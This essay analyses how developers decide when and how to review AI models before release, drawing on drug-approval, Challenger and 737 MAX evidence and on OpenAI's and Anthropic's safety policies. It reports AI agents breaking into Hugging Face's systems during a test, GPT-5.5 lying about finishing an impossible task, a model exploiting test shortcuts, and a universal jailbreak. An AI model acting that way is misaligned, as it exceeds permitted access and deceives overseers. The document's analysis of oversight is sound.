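Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid much of this difficulty by studying the end of the calendar year, a deadline unrelated to any particular drug. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea granted 18.6% of their approvals in December, compared with about 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. The researchers know of no country that formally judges its regulators on their calendar-year output. They think reviewers simply like to finish pending work before the new year.

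In the United States and the European Union, where researchers could measure later harm, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month showed a similar pattern. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also showed it in the United States, but not in the European Union.

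Cohen and colleagues also tested other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, and in the American data the result held after they adjusted for market size and priority status. Drugs whose expected decision dates fell in December caused no more harm than the rest, which suggests that companies were not timing risky applications to reach reviewers when they were busy. The effect was also larger in years when regulators issued a greater share of their approvals in December. A rise of nine percentage points in that share was associated with about 10% more reported adverse effects per December drug.

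This is probably the best evidence in any field that hurried approval lets more hazards through, but it is indirect. A report of an adverse effect doesn't prove that the drug caused it, and many effects are never reported. With the full set of controls, the American estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although the European estimate is much more certain.

Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimate the harm. Regulators in the two regions approve about 77 drugs each December, and drugs from other months average about 1,200 adverse reports each. If December drugs draw 20% more, that adds roughly 18,500 reports a year. In the American data about 7.6% of reports are deaths, which implies about 1,400 extra deaths a year, and other plausible assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. The calculation assumes that a normal review would have prevented all these deaths, for instance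 by setting a safer dose. It also leaves out patients who gained from getting a drug sooner, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether hurried review does more harm than good.

### Whether faster review is more dangerous

A review can be short without being rushed, because an agency with more staff can finish sooner and be just as thorough. Researchers disagree about whether the shorter reviews after 1992 made drugs less safe.

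Some studies counted reports of serious reactions in a drug's first years on sale. These include one by Grabowski and Wang and a 2008 study by Mary Olson of Tulane University, which AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on healthcare quality, summarises in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. Other studies counted the FDA's later actions. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) counted boxed warnings. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) counted both boxed warnings and safety withdrawals, as did a study by the campaign group Public Citizen that FDAnews reported in *Speedy FDA Approvals Could Jeopardize Safety*. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) used the broadest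 measure, which also included the FDA's safety communications.

| Study | Drugs | What happened with faster review |
|---|---|---|
| Olson, as summarised by AHRQ | 310, approved 1990–2001 | Ten months less review went with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths |
| Grabowski and Wang | New drugs introduced 1992–2002 | No association between review time and serious reactions |
| Begosh and colleagues | New drugs from before and after the 1992 Act | No significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings |
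| Public Citizen, as reported by FDAnews | Non-biologic drugs, approved 1975–2009 | 26.7% chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal after the Act, 21.2% before |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 | No association between review time and boxed warnings or withdrawals |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | 54% fewer safety events after reviews under 200 days, but 90% more after approval near a deadline |

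The two results from Downing and colleagues can be reconciled if reviewers finish quickly when a drug is straightforward. Drugs reviewed quickly would then have good safety records because they were straightforward, and drugs approved near a deadline would have bad ones partly because they were not. Downing and colleagues adjusted for the type of drug and the disease, but no database records how worried the reviewers were. Comparisons of quick and slow AI releases will have the same problem, since developers presumably take longest over the models that worry them most.

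Before the 1990s, most new drugs went on sale in Europe and elsewhere before they reached the United States, so American regulators could see what had happened to foreign patients. Faster reviews removed much of this head start. When Grabowski and Wang accounted for it and for each drug's novelty, review time no longer made a difference, but drugs with a shorter head start had more serious reactions. If they are right, some of the apparent benefit of slow review came from foreign patients' earlier use of the drugs. That supports releasing in stages at least as much as it supports a longer gate, although those early patients bore the risk.

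The studies that found no effect aren't conclusive either. Schick and colleagues had only 11 withdrawals and 30 boxed warnings, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Two of them, Michael Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, had also signed the FDA's criticism of Carpenter in 2008, and Nardinelli co-wrote the paper by Begosh and colleagues. Public Citizen, on the other side, was campaigning against hasty approvals. These affiliations don't make the results wrong, but they match the findings closely enough to be a concern.

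Schick and colleagues think reviewers could not have discerned most of the later problems from the information they had, which matters for any gate. Grabowski and Wang note that a clinical trial with a few thousand patients will usually not detect a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. It may also miss dangerous combinations with other medicines. This is the shared blind spot described in the previous section. About a third of the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed had at least one later safety event, even though all had passed a demanding review.

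Delays in approval also harm people. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimated that quicker access to drugs after the 1992 Act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, was about 56,000 years. By these estimates, the benefits of faster reviews clearly outweighed the harm. But the bound leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, which account for most of the reports that Olson and Cohen counted.

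Applying any of these percentages to AI would be a mistake. A drug is the same molecule after approval as before, and the FDA judges it against trial standards that companies know years in advance. Researchers also have hundreds of drugs to compare and can wait years for harm to appear. In Downing and colleagues' sample, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years, by which time most AI models are obsolete.

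The finding about deadlines still seems likely to apply to AI releases, because it concerns the people who approve things. According to Cohen and colleagues, the public sees how many drugs a regulator approves, but nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Reviewers at an AI company face similar pressure, and their employer also profits from the launch. One remedy that Cohen and colleagues suggest is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a deadline get one more look afterwards. An AI developer could do the same with little extra work by having reviewers re-examine any last-minute approval before widening access.

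### The approvals behind Challenger and the 737 MAX

Averages reveal little about how competent people come to approve something dangerous. Before launch, the space shuttle Challenger had to pass a formal flight readiness review with several levels, from the contractors up to senior NASA managers. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued on a conference call against launching the next morning. The forecast was very cold, and they feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would be too stiff to seal in the hot gas. Thiokol recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

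NASA managers on the call attacked the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a private break, during which four of its managers overruled the engineers. The company then sent NASA a signed approval. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision had not known of Thiokol's original recommendation.

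In the serial-approval model, each further level gets its own chance to catch a mistake. Here the upper levels had almost no chance, because they received a signed approval that did not mention the objection. The burden of proof had also reversed during the call. In a readiness review, the contractor normally has to show that a launch is safe, but Thiokol's engineers testified that they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They could not, because nobody had ever launched in such cold.

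The Challenger engineers had better evidence than they showed. When they discussed temperature, they concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, some of them in warm weather, so the cold didn't look decisive. But nearly all the undamaged flights had been warm, and every launch with joints below 65°F had suffered damage. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) later analysed the full set of earlier flights and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and about 2% at 60°F.

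If waiting five days for warmer weather would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points, the rule from the previous section clearly favors waiting, since it requires only that losing the crew and the shuttle be more than about 45 times as bad as a day's delay. The estimate extends a trend 22 degrees below any earlier flight, and the statisticians knew that Challenger had been lost. But the 24 successful launches before Challenger were much less reassuring than they must have seemed, since 24 straight successes are consistent with a failure rate of almost 12%.

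Reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX were looking at an out-of-date design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the detailed work to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made it much more powerful and let it act at low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor. Important FAA officials did not learn of the change, according to a US House of Representatives committee's final report on the aircraft (2020). Some of them had agreed, based on the earlier and milder version, to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

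Faulty sensor readings then set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that the documents Boeing had submitted never presented MCAS as a complete system. Specialists could therefore approve their own parts without anyone evaluating the whole system.

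Iterative review failed as well. Monitoring revealed the hazard after the first crash, and the FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. In December 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It judged the risk acceptable for the short time a repair should take, but the second crash happened before the repair was finished.

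Both cases are famous because they ended in disaster, and commissions don't investigate launches that a reviewer rightly stopped. So we can't infer from them how often formal approval fails, or whether fewer signatures would have worked better. They do show that a signature can be worthless when the signer hasn't seen an objection or has examined a different version of the product. The second problem is a particular risk for AI developers, because the checkpoint they test may not be the one they release.

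People who review AI models may also find the job harder. Thiokol's engineers had a physical theory of how the joint would fail and records of damaged O-rings to support it, but they still lost the argument. Someone who suspects that a model behaves differently when it is being tested may have only a few odd transcripts as evidence. Regulating AI like aircraft would also require something like aviation's agreed tests and accident investigations, which took decades to develop.

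### Stage-Gate and its agile hybrids

Researchers have studied Stage-Gate in product development for decades, but they have mostly measured whether the products sold. Cooper and his colleague Elko Kleinschmidt compared 161 business units in *Winning Businesses in Product Development* (1996). Having a formal process made no difference to performance by itself, but units with a good process, which included thorough early research and gates at which managers actually ended weak projects, performed better. Managers reported on their own companies, and Cooper has a business interest in the method, so the finding that a formal process alone made no difference is more convincing than the finding about good processes.

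Strict gates can also do damage. In *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (2008), Sethi and Iqbal found that teams facing more rigorous gates became less willing to change a project once it was under way. These teams learned less, which hurt the market performance of novel products. A team that has promised to meet certain criteria at the next gate will naturally be reluctant to say that the criteria were wrong.

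Companies have tried to get round this by loosening the gates or by running short cycles of building and testing between them. Ettlie and Elsenbach surveyed 72 engineering managers in the car industry for *Modified Stage-Gate Regimes in New Product Development* (2007). About half said their companies used a traditional Stage-Gate process, and about a third said theirs used a modified one. A newer approach combines gates with agile software methods. Cooper and Anita Sommer reported in *The Agile–Stage-Gate Hybrid Model* (2016) that early adopters among manufacturers released products faster and responded better to what customers wanted. Their evidence came from a small number of companies that had chosen to try the hybrid, with no comparison group, and they presented the hybrid as a subject for further research.

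None of these studies measured whether gates kept dangerous products away from customers. Several of the drugs above sold extremely well but were unsafe, and a gate that stopped them would count as a failure on most of these scales. The finding by Sethi and Iqbal is probably the most relevant to AI, since every frontier model is a novel product and its developer is still working out what to test for. If a developer fixes its release criteria before training and then refuses to change them, its staff have little reason to look for hazards the criteria omit. But if the product team can rewrite the criteria whenever a model fails them, the gate can't block a release.

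## Choosing what triggers a review

A developer that changes its products every week can't put every change through a full review, so it needs a rule for when to start one. The trigger can be a release, a capability threshold, a change in the model or its uses, or a date.

Each of these triggers leaves gaps. A release trigger comes too late if a model is already dangerous during the developer's internal use. A threshold trigger is slightly circular, because someone has to measure a model's abilities before knowing whether careful measurement is needed. A change trigger misses cases where the model stays the same but users find a better way to get dangerous help from it. Regularly scheduled reviews catch those cases, but a model released the day after a quarterly review could go three months without one. Developers' current rules combine the four triggers and differ most in what they require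 after a trigger is met.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. Slightly simplified, they are:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one when connected to laboratory equipment |
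| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

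OpenAI sets these thresholds for extreme harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, and people could not already have caused the same harm with older tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair, which fits the earlier conclusion that gates are most useful for irreversible harms. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these conditions.

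The two levels put the gate at different stages. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and tight security while OpenAI develops it. If the High ability is in cybersecurity, then before large-scale internal use OpenAI also requires protection against the model causing harm on its own. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards for any of the three abilities, and the framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had.

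Under OpenAI's framework, a review begins when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that the company's existing safety reports don't cover. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that is substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only staff will use it. Other examples are a big change in the conditions of use, such as publishing the weights, and any minor update that proves unexpectedly capable.

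OpenAI then relies mainly on automated tests to decide which models need closer review. It sets beforehand what score on each test would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend no further action. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. This avoids most of the circularity, since OpenAI uses a quick test to decide whether a slower one is necessary. But OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. People keep inventing better tools and methods for using a model, so a reassuring result goes out of date even if the model doesn't change.

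The framework relies heavily on judgement about whether a chance is "plausible", a new feature is "significant", and safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one but criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not mentioning a level of assurance. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

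OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time on 7 August 2026, when it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which it was still developing. Eleven days later, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it when it had to apply that level.

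It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it then paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted its large frontier run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. A strict reading of the 2025 text would have required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the new requirements were that standard, and that it held back the riskiest work until they were in place.

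Whichever reading is right, the trigger burdened the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A company that didn't take its thresholds seriously would be very unlikely to accept that.

By November OpenAI had added a simpler trigger. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to practical use by employees, and another before release to outside users. Under this stage-gate system, a review can begin without anyone showing that the model is near a threshold, though thresholds can still determine how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases.

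### Anthropic's thresholds before version 3

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Each capability threshold had a matching set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In principle, Anthropic would have to delay a model that crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

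The early policy also used dates as triggers, and Anthropic soon missed one. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It says the extra time produced better tests, and version 2.0 lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The breach was trivial and the explanation is convenient for the company, but it's consistent with the evidence from drug regulators that approvals made against a deadline are worse.

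A more serious difficulty is that a company that sets its own thresholds and safeguards can relax either one just before it applies. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company applied ASL-3 for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. The change may have been reasonable, since a determined employee with high-level access is very hard to stop.

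It can also become impossible to say with confidence which side of a threshold a model is on. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and had become more subjective than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In effect, Anthropic replaced the disputed threshold with an easier comparison against an existing model. This seems a good solution when an unnecessary report takes little work.

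### What version 3 changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy, version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, keeps capability thresholds but attaches two lists to them. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

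The difference is clearest for models that could help a well-resourced team create a new biological weapon. Acting alone, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. Under the industry-wide list, developers would need a strong argument that even well-funded attackers who try to steal the weights will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to meet an absolute standard of this kind before proceeding.

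Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If larger computers and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of models by 9 each year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

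The definition is exact but hard to use. Assessors have to estimate how quickly AI would have progressed without significant help from AI, at a time when developers use AI for a growing share of the work. They also have to estimate how much of any acceleration comes from extra staff or computing power. Anthropic can act on expected as well as observed acceleration. This is sensible because by the time a full year of doubled progress is visible, the models responsible for it will have been in use for months.

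Version 3 also adds a risk report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, in addition to the assessments it makes when it releases a model. Anthropic can release a model between reports, and version 3.3 refined how it updates its account of an individual model's risks in the meantime. Assessing all the models together can reveal growth in total risk that release reviews might miss because each release adds only a little.

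### Whether anything in the policy still binds

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, set out the case for the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In 2023 he had helped METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to develop and promote the original idea. One of his goals was to create what he calls forcing functions. If a company has announced that an ability is unsafe without certain safeguards, its staff have a good reason to build them in time. Anthropic regards this effect as one of the old policy's successes and hopes to preserve it with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of ambitious public goals against which it grades its own progress.

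Anthropic dropped the stronger promise because, it argues, catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses because its safeguards aren't ready while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The careful company can then no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might end up more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

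The argument is valid, but it depends on facts that nobody has measured well. A pause by one leading company might slow its rivals, for example by making customers or governments nervous, and safety researchers might learn a lot from slightly older models. Every developer can also make this argument. If each one continues because the others would, they may all release models that they would all have preferred to hold.

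OpenAI has had a narrower version of the same exception since 2025. It may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This exception applies only after a competitor has acted, whereas Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in advance.

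The obvious objection to Karnofsky is that little in the policy can now stop a release. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company describes the goals in its roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. It also writes the risk reports on its own models, though it aims to have outsiders review them. The goals are presumably a weaker forcing function if the only penalty for missing one is a bad grade that Anthropic gives itself.

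*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a position between the two. GovAI thinks the roadmap and risk reports are valuable for transparency, though they still depend largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

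Anthropic is still bound to some extent. It says it will maintain protections at least as robust as ASL-3 against known chemical and biological weapons, and it has made other commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. It also remains free to pause, as version 3.1 made explicit, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models.

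That pause is evidence against the simplest form of the criticism, that a company without an obligation to stop will never stop. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have no promised standard for judging that decision. Much of the old threshold's value was that it let outsiders notice when the company had broken its word, so GovAI's point only partly answers this concern.

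The most useful lesson for someone designing a release process is to decide separately when a review must happen and what must follow from it. A developer that won't promise to stop at a threshold can still promise to investigate there and publish its findings. Version 3 weakened the old requirements for what follows a review much more than those for when a review happens.

### When the European code requires an update

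Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report when it puts one of the most capable models on the European market. The report explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. If the developer later makes a deliberate change that undermines this explanation, it has to reassess the risk before releasing the change.

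OpenAI says that, in applying the code, it updates a report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". For example, further training may have changed the model's abilities, a new use or integration may have increased the risk, or a serious incident may have occurred. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks every six months whether an update is necessary. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer under the code.

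This kind of trigger catches changes that a capability threshold would miss. Suppose a developer accepts a risk because the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, and an update meant to make it friendlier also makes it easier to persuade. The model is no more capable than before, but the reason for accepting the risk no longer applies. To notice this, the developer must have written down what its reasoning depended on. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. Someone should check each proposed change against that record.

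The exemption for a model about to be replaced is more questionable. It saves work on a report that would soon be obsolete, but launch dates are not very reliable. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. A developer that skips an update because it expects to release a new model should complete the update if that model is late.

OpenAI may run what it calls light touch evaluations instead of a full assessment. It says it might do this when it releases an updated model or has any reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. The results help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report.

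### The light route for small changes

The companies' own policies also allow less work for small changes. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that the new model is significantly more capable. Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller, model on its outputs. Anthropic suggests that a developer might write one analysis for a broad category of models, so each release doesn't need its own.

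These exemptions are necessary because without them reviewers would spend most of their time on changes that don't matter, and product teams would come to see review as an obstacle. But a light route can expand until almost every change goes through it. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks in products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve changes. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, along with requirements to meet before launch.

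Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle novel and complex ones. According to the documents, however, it was considering automating reviews in areas including AI safety and risks to young people. The reviews covered product features, not frontier models, and a report of a plan can't show whether the automated reviews worked. Some may well have been more consistent than reviews by tired people with heavy workloads.

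The questionnaire is the main weakness, because the people who fill it in want to launch the product and can only report the risks they have recognised. If a team doesn't realise that a feature could help stalkers, its answers won't mention them, and the AI system will probably share this blind spot and put the feature in the low-risk group.

Small changes can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100 minor updates has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, nearly twice the 5% assumed earlier for an entire new model. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer that carefully reviews only its flagship model may miss the larger risk.

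A random audit can show whether changes that need a full review are going through the light route. Suppose four of a year's small updates should have had a full review. If the developer picks 5% of updates at random and reviews them fully, it has only about a 19% chance of finding any of the four, compared with 59% if it picks 20%. A small audit would therefore probably find nothing even if the sorting were quite bad.

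Drift is also a problem. If an automated test allows each update to raise a dangerous ability by up to 3%, ten updates could raise it by 34% without failing the test. Developers can easily prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version instead of the version it replaces.

### Sorting four changes

A hypothetical developer already sells a model that is rated High for cybersecurity, with approved safeguards, and below High for biology. The developer is considering four changes.

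The first is a new frontier model, which needs a full review before staff use it widely and another before release. The review should start without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous. The second is a behaviour update that makes the current model friendlier and less likely to refuse harmless questions. This can take the light route if it passes tests of ability and refusals.

The third change lets the model run programs on a user's computer without asking permission each time. The model's weights don't change, so repeating the old tests would be pointless. But OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a model with tools, and its biological threshold includes a model connected to laboratory equipment. A new tool could therefore put an unchanged model over a threshold, so the developer should test the model with the tool switched on.

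The last change that should trigger a review is publishing the model's weights. A year of safe use through the developer's own service is weak evidence that publishing them would be safe, because account bans and monitoring may have prevented most of the misuse. OpenAI says its tests should match the access it plans to give, which for published weights means fine-tuning the model as an attacker might. Reviewers should then ask whether they would accept the release if fine-tuning had removed all of the model's refusals.

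| Change | Starting route | Evidence needed | What would change the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Full review, before wide internal use and again before release | Tests of all tracked abilities, and of the safeguards on the version to be released | Nothing makes it lighter; a possible Critical ability moves the review into development |
| Behaviour update | Light review, then a small release | Ability and refusal tests, compared with the last fully reviewed version | Full review if a dangerous ability rises, refusals weaken, or the original safety argument no longer holds |
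| New tool permission | Targeted review | Tests with the tool switched on, including attempts to exceed the permission | Full review if the tool brings the model near a threshold or lets it act where monitoring doesn't reach |
| Published weights | Full review, however long the model has been on sale | Tests after fine-tuning to remove refusals, with no credit for monitoring or account bans | Nothing makes it lighter, because the release is irreversible |

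Developers often combine changes in one launch. If a friendlier model launches with a new tool permission, the whole release should go through the stricter of the two reviews, and the tests should cover both changes together. A model that asks fewer questions and can do more on a user's computer may be riskier than either update alone would suggest.

The table has no row for a model that the developer hasn't changed. Attackers may still have found better methods since its last review, so the developer should repeat the ability tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, using the best methods then available. It should test sooner if a serious incident involving its own model or a competitor's reveals a kind of misuse that the original tests didn't include.

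## Gathering evidence before the decision

Once a review is triggered, someone has to collect evidence for the reviewers to judge. Outside testers often get only days with a model before its release, and most of the public argument about this stage concerns that lack of time. Time matters, but some of the worst gaps in the evidence would remain even if testers had months.

### What reviewers need in hand

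Reviewers usually start by testing what the model can do. Testers give it the tools and instructions that should bring out its best performance, because a capable criminal would do the same. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which the company released in April 2026, covers capability tests of very different lengths. One is a set of 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, which a computer can run with little supervision. In another, the model spent days looking for exploitable flaws in web browsers and other widely used software.

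The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is 10% has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing every time, and testers may wrongly conclude that it can't carry out the attack. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 4%.

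Test results also depend on how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) the model can use in each attempt. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the limit on UK AISI's network simulations from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so a higher one would probably have improved it further.

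If the model has a dangerous ability, reviewers need to know how easily someone could get past its safeguards. In six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got prohibited answers to all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. The testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that reapplied the jailbreak throughout a conversation. Showing that a safeguard holds takes much longer, because six hours of failed attempts would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do in six weeks.

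Reviewers also need to know how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Tests like this can take a long time to prepare because the situation has to be believable.

Specialists who talk to the model may notice problems that scoring rules don't cover. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, held open-ended conversations with GPT-5.5 and found that it consistently recognised high-risk requests and declined to give detailed practical help. But SecureBio hadn't systematically tried to get round these refusals, so the model's potential to help experts with planning remained a critical concern for it. This kind of probing usually takes days.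 According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent at least two or three days of its week with Claude Opus 4.5 on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures.

Someone must also check the scores before reviewers rely on them. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. When people reviewed the model's work, they found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding these reduced the estimate to about six hours. A reviewer who receives only the headline number cannot tell whether such successes have inflated it. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports describe the exact system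 tested, its tools and budget, and the checks for problems such as refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks.

### How long outside testers get

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. These testers can run existing tests but usually lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

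The EU's Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially novel systems. Neither document makes 20 days an absolute minimum. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the code doesn't require outside testing if the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

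The table below compares publicly documented windows with the 20-day figure. Most of the windows come from miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked the results, so readers who need an exact figure should check the original documents. OpenAI's system card confirms the GPT-5.5 dates, and Charnock and colleagues give the same figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

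| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented window | Approximate working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 15 at most |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 5 at most |
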